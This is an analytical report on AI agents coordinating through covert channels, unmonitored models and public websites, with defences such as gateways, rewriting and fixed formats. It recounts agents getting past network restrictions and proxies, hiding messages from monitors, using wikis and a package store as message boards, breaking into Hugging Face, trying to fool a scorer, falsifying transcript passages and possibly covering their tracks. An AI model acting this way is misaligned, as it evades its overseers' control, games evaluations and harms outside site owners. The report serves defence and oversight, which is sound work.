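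AI agents can recover faster from a blocked channel. On 6 July 2026, OpenAI put a rebuilt package store into service after fixing the flaw that agents had used to gain administrator access. About 47 hours later, an agent reached the internet again. The company had closed one path but left capable agents running with other paths still open. These agents were looking for answers to their test and had no outside coordinator, but an agent directed by one could search for a new route in the same way.

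How much a short cut is worth depends on how quickly the defender notices the next opening. If a channel stays closed for *R* days after each cut, and the defender takes *D* days to find and close it again, it is open for this share of the time:

**D / (R + D)**

In July, *R* was about 2 days and *D* was at least 11.5 days, the time until the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. If that pattern had repeated, the channel would have been open about 85% of the time. If *R* had stayed at two days but the channel had been detected and closed within an hour, the share would have been 2%. If *R* had been nine and a half months, as it was for Emotet, and *D* had stayed at 11.5 days, the share would have been 4%. A defender that can't keep a channel closed for long can still get most of the benefit by watching it closely.

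This calculation fits a long operation that needs regular orders, but is too optimistic when one short order is enough. Cutting a command channel can give the ministry months against a coordinator that has to rebuild its servers, but perhaps only days against a capable agent that is looking for another way out. If the ministry suspects that an outsider has been directing an agent, it should stop the agent when it cuts the channel, and reconnect it only after replacing its credentials and checking its software.

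## Hidden messages between AI systems

Even after a ministry closes every connection it can do without, its agents still have to file reports, submit code and answer questions. Any of these can carry a second message that an ordinary reader won't notice. A *covert channel* is a path that carries information although nobody designed it to, and *steganography* means hiding a message inside content that looks ordinary. Agents need these methods only when someone is monitoring the open routes. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left messages for one another in a shared package store without hiding them.

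### The confined program and the prisoners

The problem is much older than language models. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program. The program has to do its job without passing the data to that person. Here the ministry is the customer, an agent is the program, and an outside coordinator is the program's owner.

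Lampson sorted the possible leaks into three groups:

- storage that the program can write to and an outsider can read later;
- legitimate channels, such as the bill, which the owner has to see;
- covert channels, such as the program's effect on the speed of a shared computer.

Total isolation would stop all three, but Lampson called it impractical. For the last two groups he proposed *masking*, in which the customer decides what goes into the channel. The customer would calculate the bill from published prices, and the owner could only accept it or refuse the job. Where masking takes too many resources, he suggested limiting how much a channel can carry.

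He also doubted that anyone could rigorously find every channel in even a moderately complex system. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that a system could close storage and legitimate channels with little slowdown, but that closing covert ones imposed "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty". To hide timing, for example, each program would need an artificial clock that depended only on its own activity. Because security engineers can rarely remove a covert channel, they usually measure it and narrow it.

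In *The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel*, Simmons (1984) describes two prisoners who want to plan an escape, but a warden reads all their messages and will put both in solitary confinement if he finds a code. Simmons showed that they could hide information in the part of a message that proves who sent it. If that part has *r* bits, they can use *l* of them for a hidden message and keep *r − l* bits of protection against forgery. With 64 bits, for example, they could hide 20 and keep 44. The visible message stays the same. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons adds that even detecting the channel can be as hard as breaking the cipher behind it.

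### Small orders and large weights

The daily capacity of a hidden channel is

**C = b × n**

- *b* is the number of hidden bits that each message can carry.
- *n* is the number of messages per day.

If the ministry's software agent sends 1,000 messages a day and can hide 10 bits in each, the hidden channel has a capacity of 10,000 bits a day. The table shows how long channels of different capacities would take to carry a 600-byte order (about 100 words) and 2 TB of weights.

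| Capacity of the channel | One 600-byte order | 2 TB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 10 GB a day | A few milliseconds | 200 days |
| 1 bit a second | 80 minutes | 500,000 years |
| 10,000 bits a day | 11.5 hours | 4.4 million years |
| 100 bits a day | 48 days | 440 million years |

The order is about 3 billion times smaller than the weights. A daily allowance of 10 GB has room for about 17 million such orders, and even 1 MB has room for more than 1,600. Volume limits that protect weights therefore do little to stop orders from getting through.

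Narrowing a hidden channel to 100 bits a day delays a long order by seven weeks, but a coordinator may need only a short one. Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, accepts that capacity times the number of messages limits how much information can leak, but argues that it doesn't limit the harm. A capable agent can pick out the most damaging part of a file to leak, which an ordinary program wouldn't do. One bit is enough to reveal whether a named official is under investigation, or to start a plan that both sides already have.

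On his account, a capacity limit also limits harm only if at least one of these is true:

1. The sender doesn't choose strategically what to leak.
2. The two sides lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on the same damaging fact.
3. The remaining capacity is smaller than the information in the most damaging fact.

This is a theoretical, worst-case argument. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that ordinary capacity limits still work when the harm depends on leaking thousands of records. But a defender facing capable agents can't count on the first condition, so it has to work on the other two.

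### How well current models hide and read messages

Smaller models from three companies can already pass short hidden phrases to copies of themselves when told how. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) gave each model an everyday request, a private phrase of at most 20 characters and one of six rules for hiding it. A second copy of the model then tried to recover the phrase from the answer and the rule. In 2,400 attempts each, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 1,270 phrases (53%), Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered 1,411 (59%) and Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 2,140 (89%).

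Tailor and colleagues also searched the texts with ordinary software. In 168 cases the text contained the phrase but the second copy missed it, so the models hid a phrase more often than the success rates indicate. In 706 texts the software found the phrase in patterns the rule hadn't explicitly specified, so an inspector who knew the rule could still have looked in the wrong place.

The same rates probably overstate how precisely the models communicate. When the researchers changed one character of the hidden phrase in 58 texts, Gemini still returned the original phrase 44 times. It may have guessed a likely phrase from partial evidence, which would work for common words but not for a password.

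Shirnin and Kudelya (2026), in *For Your Eyes Only*, tested seven models without giving them any rule. One copy of a model described two words, knowing which one was the target, and a separate copy had to identify the target from the descriptions. Each of the 300 word pairs ran twice, once with each word as the target. A model got credit for a pair only if it succeeded both times, so random guessing would score 25%.

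When the first copy could signal openly, five of the seven models scored above 90%. Shirnin and Kudelya then told it to conceal the signal and counted a trial as a failure if an inspecting model noticed it. Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored 92% and Gemini 3 Flash 64%, but the other five scored between 5% and 39%. In some of these failures, a model reached its word limit while working out how to conceal the signal, so a higher limit might have raised the scores.

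The inspector was a lightweight older model, each trial needed only one bit, and both copies knew they were playing a game. Neither study shows that models hide messages on their own initiative. In a 2026 test by the security laboratory Irregular, however, two agents had instructions to include credentials in a social media post. After a filter blocked them, they hid a password in ordinary text, as TechRadar's *'No one asked them to'* reports.

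### Why copies of one model may need no agreed code

A sender and a receiver normally have to agree in advance on what each signal means. Copies of the same model may be able to skip this step, because the receiving copy can work out what it would have written in the sender's place and compare that with the message it received.

People can also coordinate without communicating. When pairs of people are offered a prize for independently choosing the same number between 1 and 100, many choose 1, 50 or 100, which makes them more likely to match than the 1% expected from random choices. Economists call such choices *focal points*. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on games of this kind, with no communication. The models often did as well as human participants or better, though people clearly beat them on one set of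 questions where good answers depended on culture.

Models from the same family coordinated substantially better than mixed groups because their answers varied less. More reasoning didn't help and sometimes made coordination worse, so a defender probably can't prevent coordination by limiting how much agents reason. In Schroeder de Witt's terms, copies of a model already share a codebook, which uses none of the channel's capacity. His second condition is therefore especially hard to meet when an embedded agent and its coordinator run on the same weights.

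Models might also pass on tendencies through training data. In 2025, researchers prompted one model to show a trait, such as an obsession with cats, while it generated unrelated data. A second model trained on that data sometimes acquired the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) disputes how general this effect is and attributes it to LoRA, a retraining method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. While that dispute continues, a ministry has some reason not to train one agent on another's output.

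### Rewriting messages

A defender can put a system between two agents that rewords each message but keeps its meaning. Twentieth-century postal censors sometimes did this by hand. One changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the reply, "is father dead or deceased?", suggested that the choice of word was a code.

Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, tested rewriting on 104 answers that each had a few bits hidden in their wording, along with 104 clean answers:

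| When the system rewrites an answer | Hidden messages stopped | Clean answers rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 103 of 104 | 104 of 104 |
| When a sensitive detector flags it | 72 of 104 | 35 of 104 |
| When a cautious detector flags it | 1 of 104 | 1 of 104 |

The rewriting worked almost every time, but the cautious detector rarely triggered it. The same detector caught about half of the messages hidden by a different method, so a sender who can choose between methods will prefer the one it misses. In a small follow-up with 48 answers, switching methods raised the number of hidden bits delivered from 10 to 19, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. A defender who relies on rewriting should therefore rewrite everything that passes between the agents.

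Rewriting agents' messages to disrupt hidden communication can make the agents worse at their task. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports a test with ChatDev, a system in which several agents write software together. The agents tried to build four small games, ten times each. They fully succeeded in 15 of the 40 attempts without rewriting, in 4 with simple rewriting and in 3 with rewriting that took the context into account. Some hidden channels survived the rewriting. The sample is small, and newer models may do less damage when they rewrite.

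Dimgba and Williams also used a fixed set of hiding methods. They cite earlier work in which models learned to communicate secretly under oversight, and rewriting did not consistently stop the models from doing so. Because a rewriter has to preserve a message's meaning, it can't remove information carried by the sender's choice of what to say. For the ministry, rewriting makes most sense for prose reports and least for program code, where a small change can break something.

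### Fixed formats with few free choices

A message that can take only *K* forms can carry at most log₂*K* bits. Lampson estimated that a suitably restricted bill would leak only a few bits or tens of bits.

Suppose the ministry's procurement agent sends the software agent a weekly notice about a new contract. A notice written in free text could hide a lot of information. A form that names one of 5 suppliers and one of 12 starting months can be filled in only 60 ways, so it can carry at most 5.9 bits. At one form a week, a hidden 600-byte order would take more than 15 years to send. The agent would also have to name the wrong supplier most of the time, which officials would notice.

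The ministry can go further by having ordinary software copy the supplier's name from the signed contract, as in Lampson's masking. The agent then chooses only the month, which can carry 3.6 bits. Sending the notice at the same time every Monday, even when nothing has changed, also keeps the agent from signaling through the notice's timing.

The agents can no longer explain an unexpected problem to each other, so the ministry would need a person to handle exceptions. An agent can still signal "now" with 3.6 bits, so the receiving agent should still need a person's approval to change a critical service.

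### Denying a shared key or convention

A hidden message is useless if the receiver can't find it. In an experiment by Tailor and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered only 5 of 72 phrases when given just the general rule, but 57 after the researchers explained how to extract them. GPT-5.4-mini improved from 16 to 30. Defenders therefore have good reason to stop agents from sharing extraction instructions.

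Lampson required a confined program to keep no information between calls. The ministry can similarly clear its agents' memory between tasks, keep secret keys away from them and limit their shared files to what their work requires. The agents then have to relearn useful things about each job. Schroeder de Witt also points to theoretical work on hard-to-detect channels that need no shared secret key, provided the messages vary enough.

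He also warns that testing an agent with a false coordinator stops working if a system lets agents verify one another's identity. The ministry could keep such tests possible by holding the identity keys itself, outside the agents' reach.

#### Using models from different makers

Clearing memory doesn't remove the tendencies that copies of a model share from training, but using different models can. Tailor and colleagues gave three models the same 158 texts containing hidden phrases. Gemini 3.5 Flash had written 153 of the texts. It recovered 157 phrases, while GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one.

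Shirnin and Kudelya's results are less encouraging. They paired models from three makers on 30 word pairs and found success rates between 40% and 83%, averaging 62%. They had chosen only word pairs on which each model had already succeeded with its own copies. This made the same-model rate 100% and exaggerates the gap between same-model and mixed-model success. Even so, every combination did better than the 25% expected from guessing.

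Using models from different makers therefore makes hidden communication less reliable but does not prevent it. It would also reduce the risk that an agent and its monitor share the same blind spots. However, the ministry would have to review and secure several suppliers' products, and might have to accept a weaker model in one of its offices.

### Looking for coordinated behavior

*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that a detector may work well on one method of hiding messages but fail on another. Agents may also use a method that no defender has seen. Defenders can instead check whether agents act together in ways that their work doesn't explain.

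In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested for collusion in groups of agents that shared a task, such as dividing up software jobs or arranging hospital transfers. They scored each group's result and counted it as collusion if some of the agents together lowered the score by at least a set amount compared with normal operation. They also had a model read the agents' conversations and judge whether the agents were colluding.

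Most of the 19 models tested showed some collusion when two agents had a private channel but no instruction to collude. In other runs, agents planned to collude in their messages but often chose harmless actions. Reading only the messages can therefore overstate the damage, and watching only the actions can miss a plan that failed. The survey's criticism is that this approach works only against known encodings, but that seems wrong for the score based on actions, which doesn't depend on the messages.

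Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, proposes a detector for organizations that can't look inside one another's models:

1. It measures how closely each agent's messages, timing and tool use match the outcomes.
2. It shuffles the records of which agent did what, and measures again.
3. If the real records show a much stronger connection than the shuffled ones, something probably links the agents.
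4. It sets the alarm threshold using cases known to be clean, so that only 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000 of them would trigger a false alarm.

Ghanem argues that no detector of this kind can do better than chance below a certain rate of hidden communication. His paper contains only placeholder results, so nobody yet knows how well the detector works or what that rate is.

Such a test would be harder for the ministry to use on copies of one model, because they may act alike without communicating. Similar behavior is more suspicious when the agents come from different makers. The test also needs many examples. Over several months, it might reveal that the software agent delays a security review whenever the procurement agent favors a certain bidder, but it would probably miss a single hidden bit that triggers one damaging action.

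## Contact with unmonitored models and outside websites

The ministry's agents can exchange messages with one another and with AI systems that belong to somebody else. An *unmonitored model* is one whose inputs and outputs the defender cannot see or log. A public chatbot counts as one even if its provider records every conversation, because the ministry can't read those records.

### How an outside model differs from a human controller

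A human who runs a command channel has to read each report, think about it and write back. An outside model can do this in seconds for hundreds of agents at once. It can also suggest a solution or write a plan when the software agent can't solve a problem. Even if the ministry clears its agents' memory between tasks, an agent can leave notes with an outside model and retrieve them the next day. If the ministry has blocked contact between the software and procurement agents, an outside model that both can reach can pass instructions between them.

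An AI agent can start contact with an unmonitored model itself, without anyone having planted that model. The *Englandspiel* and MI5's operations, by contrast, depended on people who recruited agents and arranged ways to stay in touch. A chatbot that simply answers the agent's questions becomes an outside coordinator in the limited sense that it supplies help. The chatbot doesn't need a hostile aim, and its provider may not know who is asking. Investigators may find that no person was behind the contact.

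A website can help agents coordinate even if no model runs behind it. Agents that can write on a page can use it to keep notes and leave messages for one another. Suppose 300 agents work separately, and each has a 1% chance of finding a way around some restriction. On average, only three of them will find one. If they all share their findings on the same page, there is a 95% chance that at least one finds a way and all 300 can use it.

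### The German wiki and other message boards

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents turned DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers, into a message board. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). According to tbreak, the agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and succeeded on 24 May. Their activity rose sharply in June. TechSpot says the activity lasted about six weeks.

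Reuters reporters Seetharaman and Satter broke the story on 4 September in *Exclusive-OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. They reported more than 15,000 edits, while other accounts of the same research give 17,000 or 18,000 posts. These figures work out to roughly 360 to 430 a day over six weeks. The agents shared tactics for cheating on tasks, getting around OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they were doing. When the wiki's moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents took steps to preserve their messages.

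The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, discovered this in late August while searching the internet for unauthorized agent activity. About half the accounts had names that suggested a connection to OpenAI, but anyone can choose such a name. Server logs were better evidence because they linked much of the activity to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses. The researchers also saw OpenAI employees visit the wiki repeatedly after the episode. OpenAI first said it couldn't respond to a report it hadn't seen. A day later, it acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident.

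Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, said the agents' efforts to tamper with the site amounted to attempted hacking. OpenAI disagreed. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and that some people at the company, including legal advisers, resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI called the claim about its legal team false.

Satter and Seetharaman reported on 9 September, in *Exclusive-OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, that six sets of investigators had each found evidence of the agents on other sites. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, and the Nightingale group counted 23. Reuters couldn't verify every claim, but all the investigators it spoke to agreed the number was above ten. The sites included a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts teacher had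 set up in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish tech workers, and link shorteners run by two universities.

Reuters describes this behavior as closer to spam than to hacking. OpenAI hasn't publicly explained it. The researchers who found the first wiki think the company had given the agents difficult research questions and allowed them to read the web but not to post on it.

No outside coordinator appears in these accounts. The agents were trying to answer test questions, and the clearest damage was the hours the wiki's operator spent cleaning up. The cases are therefore poor evidence that outside links multiply serious harm. But they weaken premise 1 of the force-multiplier argument, that embedded systems are weak partly because they are scattered. These agents combined what they knew using only websites that anyone could edit. In the harm formula, that raises *e* without changing *o*.

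### What outsiders found

Within hours of the first report, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, was sharing more sites. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that he gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the agents' odd usernames and repeated phrases. Other investigators matched text from the wiki with identical text elsewhere. They did not have OpenAI's internal logs, so a company with those logs should be able to search faster and more thoroughly.

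The investigators' lists could give a rough estimate of the total number of sites, including those nobody has found. If two people search independently and find *n₁* and *n₂* sites, with *m* sites on both lists, the total is about *n₁n₂/m*. Lists of 18 and 23 sites with 12 in common would suggest about 35 sites. The 12 is invented, and the real lists aren't independent because the investigators started from the same wiki and looked for the same phrases. This increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

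#### Asymmetric Security's reconstruction

Asymmetric Security, a digital forensics company, published a broader investigation on 1 October, having started it only days earlier. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that the investigation covered March to 20 September and found that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from 55 targeted websites. These included sites run by the FBI, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Mayo Clinic. Most of the data was public.

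The incidents seem to have begun with harmless tasks, such as gathering Australian health statistics, according to The Straits Times' *Rogue OpenAI agents covered up tracks after hacking government websites, report says*. Asymmetric says the agents then refined their techniques within days, a process that would take human hackers months or years. OpenAI replied that most of the activity it had reviewed involved routine research.

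It remains unclear whether the agents hid their activity on purpose. They used private accounts and removed some records. Asymmetric's co-founder Pippa Thompson said they might have been hiding their activity deliberately, but Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI agents hid hacking traces on government sites* reports that the firm couldn't rule out that limits placed on them during a test had played a part. OpenAI had acknowledged in late August that its models sometimes tried, without success, to erase or change their own logs in internal tests, and this makes deliberate concealment more plausible. OpenAI's logs would be much better evidence of why an agent acted than records on outside sites, which can show what it did.

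Some of the agents' activity involved private data. Daily Pakistan's *US Govt Websites targeted by OpenAI’s Rogue AI Agents* reports that agents accessed non-public files on a website of Australia's health system. OpenAI disclosed at least 53 cases in which an agent moved an image from a user's ChatGPT activity somewhere it shouldn't have. The ministry's personnel agent could mishandle staff records in the same way, even if no coordinator had asked for them.

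Outsiders can detect only what agents leave where outsiders can read it, so they would probably have missed an agent that contacted a chatbot privately.

### The agent that questioned a chatbot

On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run contacted a public chatbot run by another company. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* takes its details from OpenAI's own report. The agent had to use an offline copy of the web to find information about a person who had published a blog post. When its searches failed, it guessed that the question came from a known benchmark and looked for the answer in the benchmark's files. It then got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached the chatbot.

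After a test question about the capital of France, the agent sent the chatbot 18 more questions. In 14 of them it shared clues from its task to get an answer, and in the other four it asked for ways to reach the web. Nobody had planted the chatbot or told the agent to contact it.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert, but the run didn't stop automatically, as it was supposed to. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. At one exchange every 20 seconds, an agent could complete about 450 exchanges in that time. OpenAI also says its training signal already penalized this behavior correctly, so the penalty alone wasn't enough to prevent it. OpenAI has logs that outsiders can't see, so its account is detailed but hard to check.

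### The supply of possible coordinators

That agent found a chatbot without anyone having to steal weights. People who want a more private coordinator can download an *open-weight model*, whose developer has published the weights, and run it without keeping logs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If so, even perfect weight security at the leading laboratories would delay most coordinators' access to a given level of ability by only about four months. The lag may be longer for particular skills, including some that a coordinator needs.

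Suppose that in the multiplier case a stolen copy of the best closed model gives *o* = 1, and the best open-weight model gives *o* = 0.8. Preventing the theft reduces the expected harm from 60 to 49. With no coordinator, it would be 5. If the defender also halves *q*, the harm falls from 49 to 33. The 0.8 is a guess, but whenever open models are nearly as good as closed ones, the coordinator keeps most of its strength despite weight security. The defender then has to rely more on the link and the embedded group.

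Weight security still delays outside access to the newest and possibly most dangerous abilities. It also keeps a coordinator from getting an exact copy of the embedded model, and such a copy would make hidden signals more reliable. But a different model can give advice in plain language, and a coordinator may not need the best model to keep notes or relay orders.

### Controls on contact with other models

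#### A logged gateway

The ministry can require its agents to send every message for an outside model through one gateway. For each message, the gateway would:

1. identify the agent and the task it is working on;
2. check that the receiving model is on an approved list;
3. record the text in both directions, where no agent can alter it;
4. limit how many messages the agent sends and how long they are;
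5. stop the agent automatically if a message breaks a rule.

Companies already sell gateways that log calls to language models, but making sure that all the traffic goes through them is harder. On 20 September, OpenAI's web proxy blocked the agent's direct request to the chatbot, but the agent found a route that the proxy didn't cover. OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent layers and says that either would have prevented the contact.

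A developer's gateway also doesn't cover agents that run on a partner's network. OpenAI reports that Irregular, one of its outside testers, meant to isolate its evaluations from the internet, but a configuration error gave the models access.

A gateway also cannot always detect whether a site uses a model. A search page or customer service form may use one, though DseWiki did not. The ministry should therefore apply the gateway's rules to every site that accepts text. The rules should also cover read-only access, because agents can leak data through the web addresses they request. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes defenses against such leaks in OpenAI's products.

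Logs help only if somebody finds the important entries. Anthropic used an AI agent to search 141,000 transcripts for incidents and missed a set in which models had internet access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that the company found this set, and a fourth case of a model breaking into an outside system, in August while collecting transcripts for METR. The ministry has only three agents, so it could check a much larger share of its logs.

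#### Authenticating the other agent

Authentication lets the ministry check who operates the agent at the other end. The operator signs the agent's messages, much as a publisher signs software updates. A 2024 technical standard already covers signatures on web requests, and OpenAI has used such signatures for its ChatGPT agent, but an old hobbyist wiki is unlikely to check them.

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, shows why a name alone isn't enough to establish who is posting. *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (Kahn, 2026) describes how some news accounts in early 2026 said agents there had asked for an encrypted channel that humans couldn't read. According to iAfrica, security researchers later concluded that people were probably behind the apparent distress in the agents' posts, and one of them said Moltbook had briefly left its credentials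 unsecured. An agent that took advice from such a site could be following a person's instructions.

With signatures, DseWiki's moderator could have identified in June whose agents were filling the site. But an agent avoiding its restrictions has little reason to sign its posts, so the operator's network would have to add the signature. Authentication also wouldn't have kept the agents apart, because they were genuine OpenAI agents talking to one another. It might help agents collude by confirming that they have found a copy of themselves, which is another reason for the ministry to hold the identity keys itself.

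#### Approving counterpart models

The ministry can test outside models and let its agents consult only the versions it approves. It can do this now by extending its list of permitted destinations. A more tentative proposal is to ask each provider to report suspicious requests from the ministry's agents, such as an agent asking an approved chatbot how to get around a network restriction.

The ministry could also run an open-weight model on its own machines and let the agents consult that. Every question and answer would stay in its logs, though the model might be slightly weaker than the best commercial one.

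Testing a model before approving it doesn't catch problems that arise later. A provider may update the model or connect it to other models and websites that the ministry never examined. An agent may also get harmful advice from an approved model by disguising the purpose of its question. And if nothing enforces the list of approved models, an agent can still use any unapproved model it can reach.

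#### Notice when agents turn up elsewhere

A company that finds its agents on another organization's site can tell the owner what they did and which records to keep. It could also share the agents' usernames and repeated phrases with other companies, which could then search their own sites for them. OpenAI says it has warned dozens of organizations. The Daily Beast's *Rogue AI Agents Meddled With U.S. Government Websites* reports that OpenAI told the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission that its models had used their sites "in unusual ways". But Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, told Reuters in September that OpenAI had not contacted him.

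Existing reporting rules cover only some cases. OpenAI has signed an EU code of practice that sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into either category. On 5 September, OpenAI promised a framework for reporting misaligned behavior.

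*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites aviation and healthcare, where formal reporting systems collect near-misses as well as accidents. The wiki would count as a near-miss in such a system. A report in June might have led investigators to the other sites months earlier.

Notice depends on whether a company recognizes its own agents and is willing to say so. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing of these failures. If those reports are right, outsiders have more reason to keep searching. Some sites also have no active owner to notify. Reuters contacted the owners of several obscure sites and got no reply.

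#### Customer checks by compute providers

A large unmonitored model needs many expensive chips. Companies that rent out chips could verify their customers' identities and question those who run large models without a clear purpose. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large training runs. A coordinator could avoid the reporting rule by running an existing model, which takes far less computing power than training one.

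Customer checks would catch some people who rent chips under a false name, but they would have missed the 2026 cases. The wiki messages came largely from a major cloud service, and the customer was apparently OpenAI itself. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that during the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents also accessed an asset belonging to a legitimate customer of Modal Labs, a cloud computing company. A provider has to watch for unusual activity after approving a customer to notice that kind of misuse. Such monitoring would still miss models that people run on their own hardware.

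## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident as a test

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face after organizing on a message board that nobody meant them to have. No other public case shows in as much detail what embedded AI systems do when a link opens between them, or what happens when their operator closes it.

### From a note to a break-in

The agents worked in sandboxes on OpenAI's research network, where they could install software from a shared package store. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it couldn't open. While looking for a way around this, it left a file in the store. On 12 May, another agent needed a missing protein database and left a note: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this and added their own.

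By 26 May, agents had drawn partly on one another's notes to find a flaw in the store that let them reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access at about that time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists this as one of several warnings the company failed to act on.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit a given software flaw, gained administrator access to the store. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the test and saw that agents were using the store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop.

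The agents' heavy use made the store fail late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders discovered the administrator access, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They brought a rebuilt store online on 6 July with tighter access, and the cyber tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or realize how much the agents' communication mattered.

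Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and started a new board the same day. On 10 July, one of them found and shared working Hugging Face credentials that someone had exposed online. Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to read private files on Hugging Face's servers. That afternoon, another agent ran its own commands on a server. In under 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one server process to having administrator access across several groups of machines. By 13 July, they had run code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

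Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July, an alert about activity inside OpenAI's own network started a new investigation. On 20 July, OpenAI found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced, and realized that its own agents were probably the attackers. It announced this on 21 July. By 23 July, it had reportedly shut down all work that used the family of research models behind most of the attack, though staff found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

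OpenAI learned of the breach about a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Staff had a chance to stop the run two weeks before the breach. Stopping it might only have delayed the attack, because the flaws in the store would have remained for later agents to find.

### What outside investigators could check

OpenAI published its account on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* the same day, describing what they found during six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack. About 95%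 of the attacking agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The investigators worked from a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts it had selected. After they noticed that these covered only a minority of the relevant activity, OpenAI supplied about 1,200 more, chosen with a simple search. To test the larger set, the investigators drew 100 messages from the board at random and could link 99 of them to an agent whose transcript they had.

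Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so GPT-5.6 Sol agents did most of the reading. Wijk and colleagues caught several mistakes by these agents and expect they missed others. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the researchers couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

The investigation had other limits:

- It covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. What happened in May, and on 19 July, rests mainly on OpenAI's account, which the investigators didn't check.
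- OpenAI could redact non-public information and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say that, except where they noted it, no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions.
- The agents also communicated in other places, though probably much less.
- At least 96 transcripts contained small passages that the agents had falsified, apparently as experiments. A more skillful falsification could have gone unnoticed.
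- METR took no payment but did accept free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The investigators also say that their choices in drafting reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

| Claim | Main support | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | Both companies found the same stolen credentials | Established |
| About 1,200 agents used the new board by 13 July | A copy of the board and nearly complete transcripts | Established, with a small margin of error |
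| About 700 of them joined the attack | An AI model's classification of the transcripts | Approximate |
| They attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored | The agents' stated reasoning, classified by AI | Likely |
| Training taught the agents to build improvised boards | OpenAI's review of one of its training runs | Inferred |
| The safeguards on OpenAI's public products would have caught the attack | OpenAI's own tests after the event | Inferred |

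### What the agents could do only together

In an ExploitGym task, an agent has to exploit a program and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a *flag*, as proof. Within hours of finding one another, the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task without doing the work. But they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained this way. They spent most of the following days looking for a way to fool the scorer.

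An agent's run normally ends when it submits its answer, so an isolated agent can't find out what the scorer does next. On the board, agents that were about to finish arranged for information about the scoring to reach the others after their own runs had ended. One of them revealed part of the command that started the scorer. An isolated agent couldn't have learned this even with more time, so it is the clearest evidence that the link gave the agents an ability none of them had alone.

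Such experiments could make an agent fail its own task. Some agents recruited others that had little time left or thought they had already spoiled their chances. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run early, but others persuaded it, and it concluded, "Sacrifice rational."

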